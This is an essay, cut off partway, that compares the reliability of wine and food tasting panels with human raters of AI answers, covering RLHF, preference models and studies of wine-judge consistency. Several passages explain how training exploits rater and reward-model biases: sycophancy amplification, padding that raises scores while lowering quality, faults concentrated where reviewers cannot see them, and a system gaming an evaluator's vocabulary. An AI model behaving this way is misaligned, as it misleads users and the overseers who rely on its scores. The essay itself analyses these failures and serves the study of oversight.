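# What the reliability of expert tasting panels says about human raters of AI outputs

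## What tasting panels and AI raters are asked to do

A tasting panel is a group of people who taste food or drink and score it separately, after which an organizer combines their scores into one result. Food companies use panels when deciding whether to sell a product, and wine competitions use them to award medals. Companies that develop AI systems use human raters in a similar way. A rater reads a model's answers and scores them, or picks the better of two. The developer then uses these judgments to train the model or to find out whether a new version is better than the old one.

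A taster judges a finished wine without having watched the winemaker at work, and a rater judges a finished answer, usually without being able to see how the model reached it. The rater also may not know the subject well enough to have written the answer unaided. Even so, the taster's score can help a wine win a medal and perhaps sell more, and the rater's score can change how the model answers other people.

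### Three jobs for a taster

Professional tasters have worked in the food and drink industries since the early twentieth century. Sensory science grew up around them, and its practitioners have become strict about which questions they ask which people. *Quantitative Sensory Analysis* (Lawless, 2013) divides the work into difference tests, descriptive analysis and affective tests.

A difference test checks whether people can tell two products apart. In the common triangle test, each judge gets three samples labeled with random three-digit codes. Two are the same product, and the judge must pick the third, guessing if necessary. The experimenter knows which sample is different, so each answer is right or wrong regardless of anyone's opinion. A guess is right one time in three, so a panel of 60 would get about 20 right by guessing alone. By Lawless's formula, at least 27 must be right before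 the experimenter can conclude, at the usual 5 percent level, that some people perceive a difference.

Descriptive analysis establishes how products differ. A panel of perhaps 8 to 12 people learns a shared vocabulary and then rates the strength of each attribute on a scale. Lawless's sample ballot for peanut butter has nineteen of these scales, from visible speckles to bitter aftertaste, and none measures how much the panelists like the product.

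Affective tests measure how much people like a product. Regular users of the product, usually 100 or more, rate it on a nine-point scale from "dislike extremely" to "like extremely", or they try two products and choose the one they prefer. In all three kinds of test, the judges normally know each sample only by its code, and they do not confer, because the statistics assume independent judgments.

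Lawless insists on matching the test to the assessors, which means not asking a trained descriptive panel whether it likes a product. Ares and Varela, in *Trained vs. consumer panels for analytical testing*, agree because training teaches assessors to set aside their own preferences, and because a panel of about ten people is too small to represent a market. They are less convinced that ordinary consumers cannot do analytical work. In several studies they review, consumers' average scores distinguished the samples much as a trained panel's did, although individual consumers used the scales very differently.

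Wine judging fits this scheme badly. In a study that UC Davis summarizes, three-quarters of the tasters were winemakers and most of the rest were traders or researchers, yet they were asked to score "overall quality" on a 20-point scale, which is close to a question for consumers. Limited resources are part of the explanation. Wines & Vines (2010) reported Lawless's point that large food processors, which had the staff and money, developed the formal methods, while small and medium-sized wineries have too few people and too little wine for statistically valid studies.

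A rater who chooses the better of two AI answers is also doing something like an affective test, not a discrimination or descriptive test. The choice does not show whether the rater could detect a difference in accuracy between the answers, or in what respect one was better. A developer who wants to know those things has to set a different task.

### How a rating becomes training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce outputs that human raters are predicted to prefer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025; current version September 2026) describes the basic method. The developer starts with a language model that already answers questions instead of just continuing a text. Raters compare pairs of its answers, and the developer uses their choices to train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer raters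 would prefer. The developer then uses the reward model's scores to adjust the first model.

Why pairs, and not marks out of ten? People give inconsistent marks, and *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) presents the comparison of two outputs as the usual remedy. The reward model still has to turn those choices into a number for each answer. The standard way of doing so, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that every answer has a hidden reward *r*, and that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the gap between the two rewards:

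$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If responses A and B have equal rewards, the chance that a rater prefers A is 50 percent. A gap of 1 in A's favor raises it to 73 percent, and a gap of 2 raises it to 88 percent. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards, so adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) explains that, for this reason, pairwise data can identify only differences in reward. A comparison therefore doesn't show whether either answer was good. Even if both answers to a medical question are wrong, the comparison still produces a winner. The food industry's paired preference test has the same limitation, but the nine-point scale has a midpoint, "neither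 like nor dislike", and a product that scores below it has failed.

In the last stage, the model writes several answers to each of many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to read these answers. Because the reward model stands in for the raters on questions they never saw, their habits of judgment, good and bad, affect answers well beyond the pairs they compared. The reward is, in Lambert's description, at best a proxy for what the developer wants, so developers limit how far training optimizes for it.

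People also rate outputs to evaluate models that are already trained. On the public platform Arena, users compare answers from two models without knowing which model wrote which, much as judges at a wine competition taste blind. Elsewhere, raters or subject experts label and score outputs one at a time. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, argue that human judgments remain necessary wherever end users have to agree with the model's decisions, as in detecting abusive language or identifying the main points of a meeting.

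RLHF no longer dominates the training that follows pretraining. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which suits mathematics, code and other work whose correctness can be checked. AI models now supply many of the preference labels too. Academic studies find those labels about as useful as human ones, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and buy it from specialist vendors. A typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones while the two sides settle what they want. Raters work from long instructions full of priorities and corner cases, which makes their task even more like that of wine judges, who also get a detailed brief and then give a single overall verdict.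 Lambert leaves open whether raters follow the instructions or their own values.

AI companies publish little about what they ask raters to do. Anthropic reports in its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", the last of which means trying to provoke bad behavior. According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company and its vendors create training data, some of it with experienced professionals who reproduce real office work. The summary has no separate entry for ratings.

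### Reliability, consensus and validity

A score can be trustworthy in one sense and worthless in another, so the senses need separate names.

Reliability is how closely one judge's repeated judgments of the same sample match. A judge who gives a wine 16 points out of 20, and gives it 16 again when it is served under a different code, is reliable on that wine. The organizers tested the winemakers in the UC Davis summary this way, by hiding duplicates among the other glasses. A sample presented again without the judge's knowledge is called a blind replicate, and an AI answer can be presented to a rater again in the same way.

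Consensus is how closely different judges agree about the same sample. If nine out of ten raters prefer the same summary of a meeting, consensus is high, even if their reasons differ.

Validity is how closely judgments match the quality they are meant to measure. If a rater is asked which of two answers about a drug's dose is more accurate, the rater's choices are valid to the extent that they pick out the more accurate answer.

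Outcome-only judgment is a description of the judge's situation, and not a grade for the judge's work. It means judging a finished product or answer without seeing or understanding how it was produced. A rater who runs a program, sees the expected number appear and approves it, without being able to read the code, is making an outcome-only judgment. (The alternative, checking the steps as well, goes by the name of process supervision.)

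Of these, validity is what anybody who pays for a panel wants, and it is the hardest to measure, because someone must know the right answer independently of the judges. The experimenter knows it in a triangle test, but nobody has an independent right answer for the overall quality of a wine or the best advice to a friend in trouble. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction among research tasks. It calls a task crisp if success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer, and fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria. Even on the fuzziest task, reliability can be measured by giving a judge the same item twice, and consensus by adding a second judge, so people tend to collect those figures.

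Measures of reliability and consensus are worth collecting because a judge's scores cannot be valid unless they are reliable, and the judges on a panel cannot all be valid unless they agree. If a judge gives the same unchanged wine 18 points one day and 11 the next, at most one of those scores can be right, and nobody can tell which. If a panel splits 60 to 40 over a question with one correct answer, at most 60 percent of its members are correct.

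Raters should be expected to agree only when there is a single quality to find. When the question is what people like, a split panel may reflect real differences in preference. Lawless warns that an average liking score can hide one group that loves a product and another that detests it. Kraus and Kroll make a similar point about AI ratings. They call disagreement noise when it comes from inattention or unclear instructions, and signal when it reflects raters' different experiences and beliefs. They want developers to keep the signal.

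Neither reliability nor consensus shows that raters are judging the right thing. A rater who always chooses the longer answer is perfectly reliable, and ten such raters would agree perfectly, but none of them would have assessed accuracy. Kraus and Kroll recount how a group at UCLA sorted television programs by how violent they were and worked hard to make its coders agree. The coders did agree, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime series *Walker, Texas Ranger*. Experts can also agree on something false. Bowkis and colleagues recall that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium supposed to carry light waves, which does not exist.

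### Where the two settings differ

Taste is partly a matter of preference. Scott Alexander, in *Is Wine Fake?* (2022), compares wine with pizza. In his comparison, a pizza can be objectively bad because it is burnt or cold, but there is no objectively best pizza, and people who prefer different styles are not making a mistake. How valid an expert's wine score is also depends on its purpose. Studies in another UC Davis summary provide no evidence that wine expertise predicts what consumers will like or what will sell, which is a serious problem for a score meant to forecast sales but not for one meant to record technical faults. Some AI outputs are also a matter of preference. Much of what RLHF changes is tone and style, where the rater's preference is close to what the developer wants to measure. But many outputs are true or false, and a rater who prefers a false answer is making a mistake,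 unlike a diner who enjoys the cheaper wine. On some questions, AI developers can look up the answer and use it to mark the rater, which wine competitions mostly cannot do.

A rater can also put two answers next to each other, reread both and look up a claim, whereas a taster can take only one sample at a time. Even a "side-by-side" tasting is, as Lawless observes, really a sequence with short gaps, and tasters have water and crackers between samples because the palate tires and flavors linger. The rater's advantage is smaller than it looks, because a paid rater with a queue of comparisons may not reread. Kraus and Kroll caution that long or complicated rating tasks produce errors through fatigue, and Lambert lists among the known faults of preference data a tendency for the opening of an answer to sway the choice more than it should.

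A wine stays the same whatever scores the panel gives it, though the winemaker may make the next vintage more to the judges' liking. A model under RLHF is repeatedly changed in whatever direction raises the predicted score, and this is the difference that matters most for supervision. Bowkis and colleagues argue that such training concentrates a model's remaining mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. They are writing about AI systems that carry out safety research, but the reasoning applies to any training on approval. Suppose a model gives 100 faulty answers, and raters would notice the fault in 50 of them. Training on the ratings removes 45 of the noticeable faults and none of the others, since nobody marks those down. The total falls from 100 to 55, which is an improvement, but the share of faults that raters can't see rises from half to about nine in ten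 (50 of 55). The same raters would find only five faults in the new model.

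## Theory: what averaging noisy judges can and cannot repair

An organizer who distrusts one judge's score can hire more judges and average their scores. Averaging partly cancels errors that go in different directions, which makes the average better than a typical single score, but it doesn't remove an error that all the judges share. How much a panel helps therefore depends on how much of each kind of error there is. Fairly simple algebra, part of it developed for taste tests, gives the size of the improvement.

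### The parts of a score

Suppose judge *i* scores sample *j*, which could be a wine or an AI model's answer. The score *X* has three parts:

$$X_{ij} = T_j + B_j + E_{ij}$$

*T* is the sample's true quality, meaning whatever the organizer wants to measure. *B* is shared bias, the average error judges make on that sample. If raters on average score a long answer two points too high, *B* is 2 for that answer. *E* is the judge's own remaining error, which averages zero across all the judges the organizer might have hired.

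Some of a judge's error persists across tastings, and some changes from one tasting to the next. A judge who dislikes oak marks down an oaky wine every time, while a judge with a tired palate may mark it down only once. *Disentangling Wine Judges' Consensus, Idiosyncratic, and Random Expressions of Quality or Preference* (Bodington, 2017) used blind replicates to estimate components like these in real wine scores.

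The distinction explains why judges usually agree with themselves more than with each other. Suppose true quality and shared bias together account for 34 percent of the variance in a competition's scores, the judges' lasting personal tastes for 16 percent, and passing errors for 50 percent. A judge who unknowingly tastes the same wines twice brings the same tastes and biases to both rounds, so the two sets of scores correlate at 0.50. Two different judges have only quality and shared bias in common, so their scores correlate at 0.34. Nobody can tell from the scores alone how much of that 0.34 is quality and how much is bias, since both make judges agree.

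### The ceiling that reliability puts on validity

Call the repeatable part of a judge's score *S*. It contains true quality, shared bias and the judge's lasting tastes. The rest is passing error, which by assumption has nothing to do with quality. Reliability, *r*, is the share of the score's variance that comes from *S*. Passing error adds to the spread of the scores without adding anything to their relationship with the truth, so it dilutes the correlation between them:

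$$\text{corr}(X, T) = \text{corr}(S, T) \times \sqrt{r} \le \sqrt{r}$$

A judge's scores cannot correlate with true quality more strongly than the square root of the judge's reliability, because no correlation can exceed 1. For a reliability of 0.50, the maximum is about 0.71. A judge's correlation with true quality can be higher than the correlation between two rounds of his own scores because temporary error affects both rounds, while true quality contains no such error.

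A judge reaches the ceiling only if everything repeatable in the judge's scores reflects quality. In the imaginary competition, some of it reflects personal taste, and the ceiling for a typical judge is the square root of 0.34, or 0.58. An exceptional judge could do better if what looks like personal taste is really an ability to notice things the others miss. Ashton (2012), in *Reliability and Consensus of Experienced Wine Judges*, treats both reliability and consensus as necessary for expertise in wine judging.

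The calculation also requires an accurate estimate of *r*. If a rater recognizes a repeated answer and copies the earlier score, the measured reliability will be too high, and so will the ceiling calculated from it.

### How much a larger panel helps

When *k* judges score the same samples, the part that they have in common stays in the average at full strength. Their own errors shrink, because the variance of an average of *k* independent errors is only 1/*k* of the variance of one. If two judges' scores correlate at *r*, the common part is a share *r* of the variance and each judge's own error is the remaining 1 − *r*. The reliability of the panel's mean is then

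$$R_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. *R* is the expected correlation between this panel's mean scores and those of another panel of the same size, drawn from the same pool of judges. With *r* = 0.34, *R* is 1.36 / 2.02, or about 0.67, for four judges and 3.40 / 4.06, or about 0.84, for ten.

The table also shows the ceiling on validity for each panel size, first if true quality is the only thing the judges' scores have in common. The last column shows the ceiling if 0.20 of the 0.34 comes from quality and 0.14 from a shared bias unrelated to quality.

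| Judges | Reliability of the mean | Correlation with the truth, no shared bias | Correlation with the truth, with shared bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few judges. With shared bias, the correlation with the truth cannot exceed 0.77 (the square root of 0.20 / 0.34), however many judges the organizer hires. The reliability column is the same with or without shared bias, so an organizer who looked only at it would conclude that 100 judges had almost eliminated error.

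The formula assumes that all judges make equally large errors and that every pair agrees to the same degree, but wine judges vary in both respects. Bodington (2023), in *Stochastic error and biases remain in blind wine ratings*, cites evidence that the variability of scores differs between judges and between wines, and finds that correlations between pairs of judges at the California State Fair mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. The formula therefore describes an average panel, and a particular panel may do better or worse.

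Averaging also assumes that the judges use the scale in the same way. Bradley (1953) warned in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation* that some panel members spread their scores over the whole range while others use only part of it. A simple average gives the judges who spread their scores more influence on the ranking, whether or not they are better judges.

Independence is the assumption that matters most. If judges confer, or see one another's scores, their errors become correlated, and each extra judge adds less new information. With a correlation of only 0.1 between raters' errors, the mean of 100 raters is no more precise than the mean of about nine independent ones. The choice of samples matters too. Adding a few spoiled wines to a flight raises agreement among the judges, because they all mark those wines down, but it doesn't make anyone better at telling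 the good wines apart.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A small example shows how a larger panel can make a decision worse. Answer A is truly one point better than answer B, but raters as a group overrate B by 1.5 points, so on average they score B half a point higher. Each score also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 3, which gives the difference between one rater's two scores a standard deviation of 3 × √2, or about 4.24. Because this noise is often larger than the half-point gap, a single rater still scores A higher about 45 percent of the time.

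Averaging the scores of 100 raters divides the standard deviation of the difference by ten, to 0.42. The half-point gap in B's favor is now more than one standard deviation, so the panel ranks A first only about 12 percent of the time. Without the shared bias, one rater would rank A first about 59 percent of the time, and 100 raters about 99 percent. Averaging brings the result closer to the raters' average opinion, which is useful only if that opinion is right.

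A bias does this damage only if it favors some samples over others. If raters overrated every answer by 1.5 points, A would still come out ahead. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, notes that a constant error does no harm when a developer picks the highest-scored answer.

This helps reconcile two experiments that seem to disagree about whether bias or noise is worse. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes reward models trained on deliberately corrupted ratings. Systematic shifts in the ratings made almost no difference on two benchmarks. When half the labels were random, accuracy on one benchmark fell from 84 to 76 percent, and when all of them were random it fell close to chance. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) reports the opposite for simulated raters. Consistently high or low ratings, and especially ratings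 squeezed into a narrow range, did more harm than random variation. The results probably differ because the experiments measured success differently. The benchmarks test which answer gets the higher score, which a general shift does not affect. The simulation tested how well a system predicted the ratings themselves, so a shift counted as an error. In both experiments the bias affected how raters used the scale, and neither reproduced the situation of A and B, in which raters favor one kind of answer.

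A bias of that kind could come from working conditions as well as from opinions. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress may change which answers raters reward. They present no new data, but their statistical argument is sound. More ratings will average out the effect if stress pushes raters' choices in random directions, but not if it mostly pushes them in one direction, even when each rater works alone and becomes stressed independently of the others.

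### Turning comparisons into scores

In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, worked out how to turn choices between two items into scores, starting from the fact that people are inconsistent. Someone who looks at the same handwriting specimen on several occasions sees a little more excellence in it on some days than on others. Thurstone treats these impressions as a normal distribution around a typical value, and supposes that a person comparing two specimens picks the one that makes the better impression at that moment. If the typical values are *S*₁ and *S*₂, the standard deviations of the impressions are *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, and the correlation between the impressions is *ρ*, then

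$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \Phi\left(\frac{S_1 - S_2}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given number of standard deviations. The correlation is there because a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which does not change the choice between them. It can also be negative, when a fine specimen makes the one beside it look worse. Thurstone's simplest version, known as Case V, assumes equal standard deviations and is usually stated with no correlation. If judges then prefer specimen 1 on 76 percent of occasions, the two specimens are one standard deviation apart. The 45 percent in the example of A and B comes from the same calculation.

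The Bradley–Terry model, which developers use to train reward models, is a close relative with its own history in food research. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, and Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, recalls that his interest in the subject came from sensory difference testing, although Ernst Zermelo had proposed the same model for chess in 1929. Each item has a positive worth *π*, and

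$$P(1 \text{ preferred to } 2) = \frac{\pi_1}{\pi_1 + \pi_2}$$

In the Bradley-Terry model, an item with a worth of 3 beats an item with a worth of 1 three times out of four. The rewards in a reward model are the logarithms of these worths. Bradley showed in 1953 that replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's model with a very similar bell-shaped curve gives the Bradley-Terry model. In practice, the two models give nearly the same results.

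Both models assume that each item has one position on one scale, and that judges depart from it only at random. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several assumptions behind reward models, including that preferences are transitive, that a single number captures them and that the rater's identity has no effect. Real raters violate these assumptions. For example, they may prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity, a cycle that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives as a standard violation. Most ranking methods also treat all raters as equally good, according to *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), although some newer ones estimate each rater's quality.

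Thurstone thought it safe to pool many people's judgments of handwriting unless the group was "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements". A small taste test that Bradley and Terry reported in 1952 shows what can happen when a group is split. Two tasters compared roast pork from pigs raised on three diets, with five comparisons of each pair of diets. Diet 1 won only one of its ten comparisons for one taster, but seven for the other, more than either of the other diets. In the pooled results the diets won 8, 12 and 10 comparisons, which reflects neither taster's preferences and is no clear evidence of any difference between the diets. Yet if the tasters had shared the same preferences, chance would produce disagreement this large only about 1.4 percent of the time.

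Analyzing the judges separately reveals this kind of disagreement, but not a bias they all share. Neither model has a term for shared bias, so the bias becomes part of the item's estimated quality. In the example of A and B, raters choose B about 55 percent of the time, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to enough of their choices gives B a reward about 0.19 higher than A's. With more comparisons, the estimate would be more precise, but B would still rank above A.

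A good statistical fit also doesn't show that the judges are right. Bradley found that the model usually fitted data from food technology and consumer tests well. But Revelle, in the documentation for a program that applies Thurstone's method, warns that 100 random rankings also produce a practically perfect fit. In random rankings, every item comes first in about half of its comparisons, and the model fits that pattern by giving all the items nearly equal values.

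### Keeping the output with the highest score

Wine competitions give their top medals to the highest-scored wines, and AI developers often generate many answers and keep the one that a reward model scores highest. The winner is probably good, but its score probably also includes a favorable error, since such errors help a wine or an answer win.

If scores correlate with true quality at 0.71 and both follow normal distributions, the highest of 100 scores will on average be about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean score. The winner's expected quality is the correlation times that lead, 0.71 × 2.5, or about 1.8 standard deviations above the mean quality. If quality and error each have a standard deviation of 2 points, the winning score is on average about 7.1 points above the mean score, but the winner's true quality is only about 3.5 points above the mean quality, so about half of its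 apparent lead is due to luck.

Choosing by noisy scores is still worthwhile. A perfect judge would have picked a sample 2.5 standard deviations above the mean in quality, so the noisy judge gets about 71 percent of the possible gain. Picking the best of 1,000 instead would raise the expected quality from 1.8 to about 2.3 standard deviations. But the winning score tends to overstate the sample's quality. Statisticians call this the winner's curse or the optimizer's curse, and animal breeders have long allowed for it when predicting the offspring of their best animals.

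Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured the effect in AI systems that repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a new version if it scores better on a small test. The scores come from questions with known answers, and the noise comes from using only a few questions. With the same 16 questions in every round, the final version's score was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on other questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

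The bias is larger when most proposed changes are harmful, as they were in these experiments once the first rewrite had improved a very short starting instruction. In a simple example from Hu and Tang, a change makes the system one unit worse, and the measurement error has a standard deviation of one unit. A developer who accepts only changes with a positive measured gain will accept this one about 16 percent of the time. In those cases, the measured effect is on average 1.53 units too high, so the one-unit loss looks like a gain of about half a unit.

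A fresh test corrects the estimate. When Hu and Tang scored the original and current instructions on 64 questions not used in the selection, the average overstatement of the gain disappeared, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. A wine competition could do the same by having a new panel retaste the winners. This would remove the effect of the first panel's lucky errors, but not of any biases the two panels shared.

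### Errors that a producer can exploit

In a single round of selection, a shared bias unrelated to quality does the same damage as random noise of the same size. The bias does more damage when producers can respond to the scores, because they can exploit it. If judges overrate sweetness, a winemaker can add sugar, and every judge on every panel will reward it. The winemaker cannot exploit random noise in the same way, because no change to the wine determines whether next year's judges taste it on a good day.

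The effect on quality can then be negative. If each paragraph of padding makes an answer half a point worse, but raters give it a full point of undeserved credit, the score rises by half a point per paragraph. After ten paragraphs the score is 5 points higher and the answer is 5 points worse, and hiring more raters only confirms the higher score. Random noise does not cause this kind of decline. In the earlier example, it reduced the gain from picking the best of 100 answers, but the chosen answer was still well above average.

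Training can also turn a slight bias in raters' preferences into a nearly uniform habit. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes an idealized form of RLHF that seeks high rewards while staying close to the original model. Its solution multiplies the original probability of each answer by *e*^(*βr*), where *r* is the answer's reward and *β* measures how hard the training pushes for reward, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives answers A and B half the time each, and B's reward is 0.19 higher, reflecting the 55 percent of raters who preferred it. With *β* = 1, the trained model also gives B 55 percent of the time. That share rises to 87 percent with *β* = 10 and 98 percent with *β* = 20.

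Shapira and colleagues study sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. They show that under weak training pressure, agreement becomes more common if agreeing answers earn a higher average reward than correcting ones. Agreement may not earn the higher average even when most raters favor it, because a few comparisons in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many that agreement wins narrowly. In tests with public reward models, agreeing answers earned the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts containing a mistaken belief.

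The reward model can introduce biases that the raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of answers correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models, but at −0.12 with people's choices. Training exploits the reward model's errors as readily as the raters' because the reward model supplies the scores.

A bias also does more harm when the producer can find outputs that benefit from it. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a flaw that earns it an extremely high score. A developer who keeps the highest-scoring of ten answers will select a flawed one about 1 percent of the time, but one who keeps the highest-scoring of 1,000 will select a flawed one about 63 percent of the time. Training can make the flaw common. Wahi adds that a producer can exploit an evaluator's weakness without understanding it, by repeatedly keeping whatever scores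 well. In one case Wahi describes, an automated process revised an AI system's instructions, and the share of the system's explanations that an automated evaluator passed rose from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The new instructions used the evaluator's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job, had not changed.

A developer who knows about a particular bias can correct for it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making a model more sycophantic. To apply this penalty, the developer needs a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief. Even then, training may produce answers that flatter the user without triggering the detector.

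## Do judges agree with themselves and with one another?

How much a panel can correct for its judges' errors depends on their reliability (how well each judge agrees with themselves) and their consensus (how well they agree with one another). Both have to be measured, and researchers have done so many times with wine judges. They have also often measured agreement between raters of AI outputs, but tests in which one rater judges the same answers twice are fewer and much smaller.

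### Three glasses from one bottle

The best-known repeat test took place at the California State Fair's commercial wine competition from 2005 to 2008. Robert Hodgson, a retired professor who owned a small winery, reported it in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008). The organizers gave each panel of four judges a flight of 30 wines and hid some wines in it three times, pouring from the same bottle each time. Between 65 and 70 judges took the test each year.

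A typical judge's scores for the three glasses had a standard deviation of 3.6 points, on a scale that in practice runs from 80 to 100. With that much scatter, two of a judge's scores for the same wine differ by more than 5 points about a third of the time. Roughly one judge in ten always kept the three scores within a single medal band, while another tenth sometimes gave the same wine a bronze and a gold.

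A judge's consistency in one year had a correlation of −0.01 with the same judge's consistency in the next, so the results gave the organizers no reason to invite back only the consistent tenth. Some judges may still have been better than others, because a few triplets give only a rough estimate of a judge's scatter, and rough estimates correlate poorly even when there are real differences. But a single test of this length is a weak basis for accrediting anyone.

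Hodgson found that in about 18 percent of cases, a judge gave all three glasses of the same wine exactly the same score. People often misquote this figure as the share of wines that got the same medal three times. That share must be higher, because a medal band covers several scores.

Most of those identical scores went to wines that the judge rejected. If scores for every wine had varied with a standard deviation of 3.6, a judge would have given three identical scores only about 3 percent of the time, even when scoring in steps of two points. Identical scores were more common than that, so the scatter must have varied from wine to wine. Hodgson found that judges were more consistent about wines they disliked than about wines they liked. The scale may exaggerate this difference, since a judge who has decided against a medal has little reason to choose between 80 and 82.

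The other misquoted result concerns whole panels. Hodgson tested whether the differences between wines, and between judges, were larger than the scatter among identical glasses could explain. The wine had a statistically significant effect in 45 of the 65 panels. In 30 of those it was the only significant factor, and in the other 15 the judges mattered too, as they would on any panel with one strict member and one lenient one. The remaining 20 panels showed no significant difference between wines, but some of them may have had repeated wines of much the same quality. Retellings cite only the figure of 30 and wrongly conclude that more than half the panels could not tell the wines apart.

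### Repeat tests in other tastings

A larger dataset comes from a course for wine professionals run by the Australian Wine Research Institute. *Evaluation of the consistency of wine quality assessments from expert wine tasters* (Gawel and Godden, 2008) analyzed the scores of 571 tasters over 15 years. The tasters knew the course was testing them, but not which wines in each large flight were duplicates.

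Whether judges agreed with themselves depended on the statistic. One measured whether the wines kept their relative places from the first scoring to the second, and another measured how many points the scores moved. A judge who gives every wine two points more the second time does perfectly on the first measure and badly on the second. Two-thirds of the judges were significantly reliable on red wines by the first measure, but only half were on whites. Most judges were consistent on both reds and whites by the second measure. A judge can fail the first and pass the second by giving every wine nearly the same score, but Gawel and Godden found that most of their judges spread their scores. They also checked how often both scores fell in the same quality category, and agreement ranged from moderate to very high, again better for reds.

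Gawel and Godden suggest that judges may have scored reds more consistently because they used the color, which tends to go with flavor in red wine. If so, some of the repeatability came from seeing the same color twice, which did not necessarily make the judges more accurate.

*The Distribution of Ratings Assigned to Blind Replicates* (Bodington, 2017) examines four tastings in which judges unknowingly rated the same wine more than once. About a third of the judges came within one rank of perfect consistency, and two-thirds came within two ranks. Few were perfectly consistent, but the repeat ratings were closer together than chance would make them. Bodington treats a single rating as a draw from a probability distribution, whereas much research on wine had treated it as a fixed fact about the judge's opinion.

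Ashton's 2012 review averaged the results of many such studies. Experienced wine judges' repeated scores correlated at 0.50 on average (reliability), and different judges' scores at 0.34 (consensus). The imaginary competition in the discussion of theory used both numbers. Wine judges were lower on both measures than all six other professions Ashton compared them with, though only slightly lower on consensus. Those professions included medicine, auditing and weather forecasting, and their mean reliability ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 and their mean consensus from 0.37 to 0.75.

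Combining judges' scores makes them more reliable, as the Spearman–Brown formula predicts. In a wine study by Lawless, individual judges had a reliability of 0.53, and the panel's mean score had a reliability of 0.90. Gawel and Godden found that combining three tasters' scores improved consistency for reds, with a less clear gain for whites. Given Ashton's averages, the mean scores of ten judges would correlate slightly better with a second round by the same judges (about 0.88) than with a round by ten new judges (0.84).

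### From one judge to thirteen competitions

Ashton's 0.34 is an average, and individual judges vary a good deal around it. In *Rate the Raters*, Bodington (2021) took 54 judges who had rated 2,811 wines at a commercial competition and measured how closely each judge's ratings followed those of other judges. Most showed a strong positive correlation, but about 10 percent, or roughly five judges, gave ratings indistinguishable from random ones. Hodgson's near-zero correlation from year to year is a reason not to assume that the same five would do so again.

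Hodgson's *An Analysis of the Concordance Among 13 U.S. Wine Competitions* (2009) compared the results of more than 4,000 wines and found an average correlation of 0.11 between two competitions. Of the 2,440 wines entered in more than three competitions, 47 percent won at least one gold medal, but 84 percent of those gold medalists won no award in at least one other competition.

Awarding medals at random would produce similar results. If every competition gave gold to a random 12 percent of its entries, a wine entered in five competitions would have a 47 percent chance of winning at least one gold. Winning gold at one competition did not raise a wine's probability of winning it at another, so Hodgson concluded that chance greatly influenced which wines won.

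Noise in individual judges can't fully explain a correlation between competitions as low as 0.11. Suppose each competition used a panel of four, drawn from a common pool of judges who correlate at 0.34. Two panels' mean scores should then correlate at about 0.67. For the panels to correlate at 0.11, individual judges would have to correlate at only 0.03. Other factors must also lower the correlation. Competitions recruit different kinds of judges and set their own rules for medals, and most of the information in a score is lost when it is converted to a medal. Wineries also enter wines they think have a chance, so the worst wines are not judged. These explanations don't make medals more useful to a shopper who takes one as a sign that the wine beat others on quality.

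### Asking an AI rater again

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) contains a small repeat test of people who rate AI answers. The researchers were studying whether people like it when a chatbot uses what it knows about them. Participants supplied questions from their own ChatGPT history. For each question, they compared an answer written with access to personal facts about them and one written without, and rated one as much better or slightly better, or the two as about the same.

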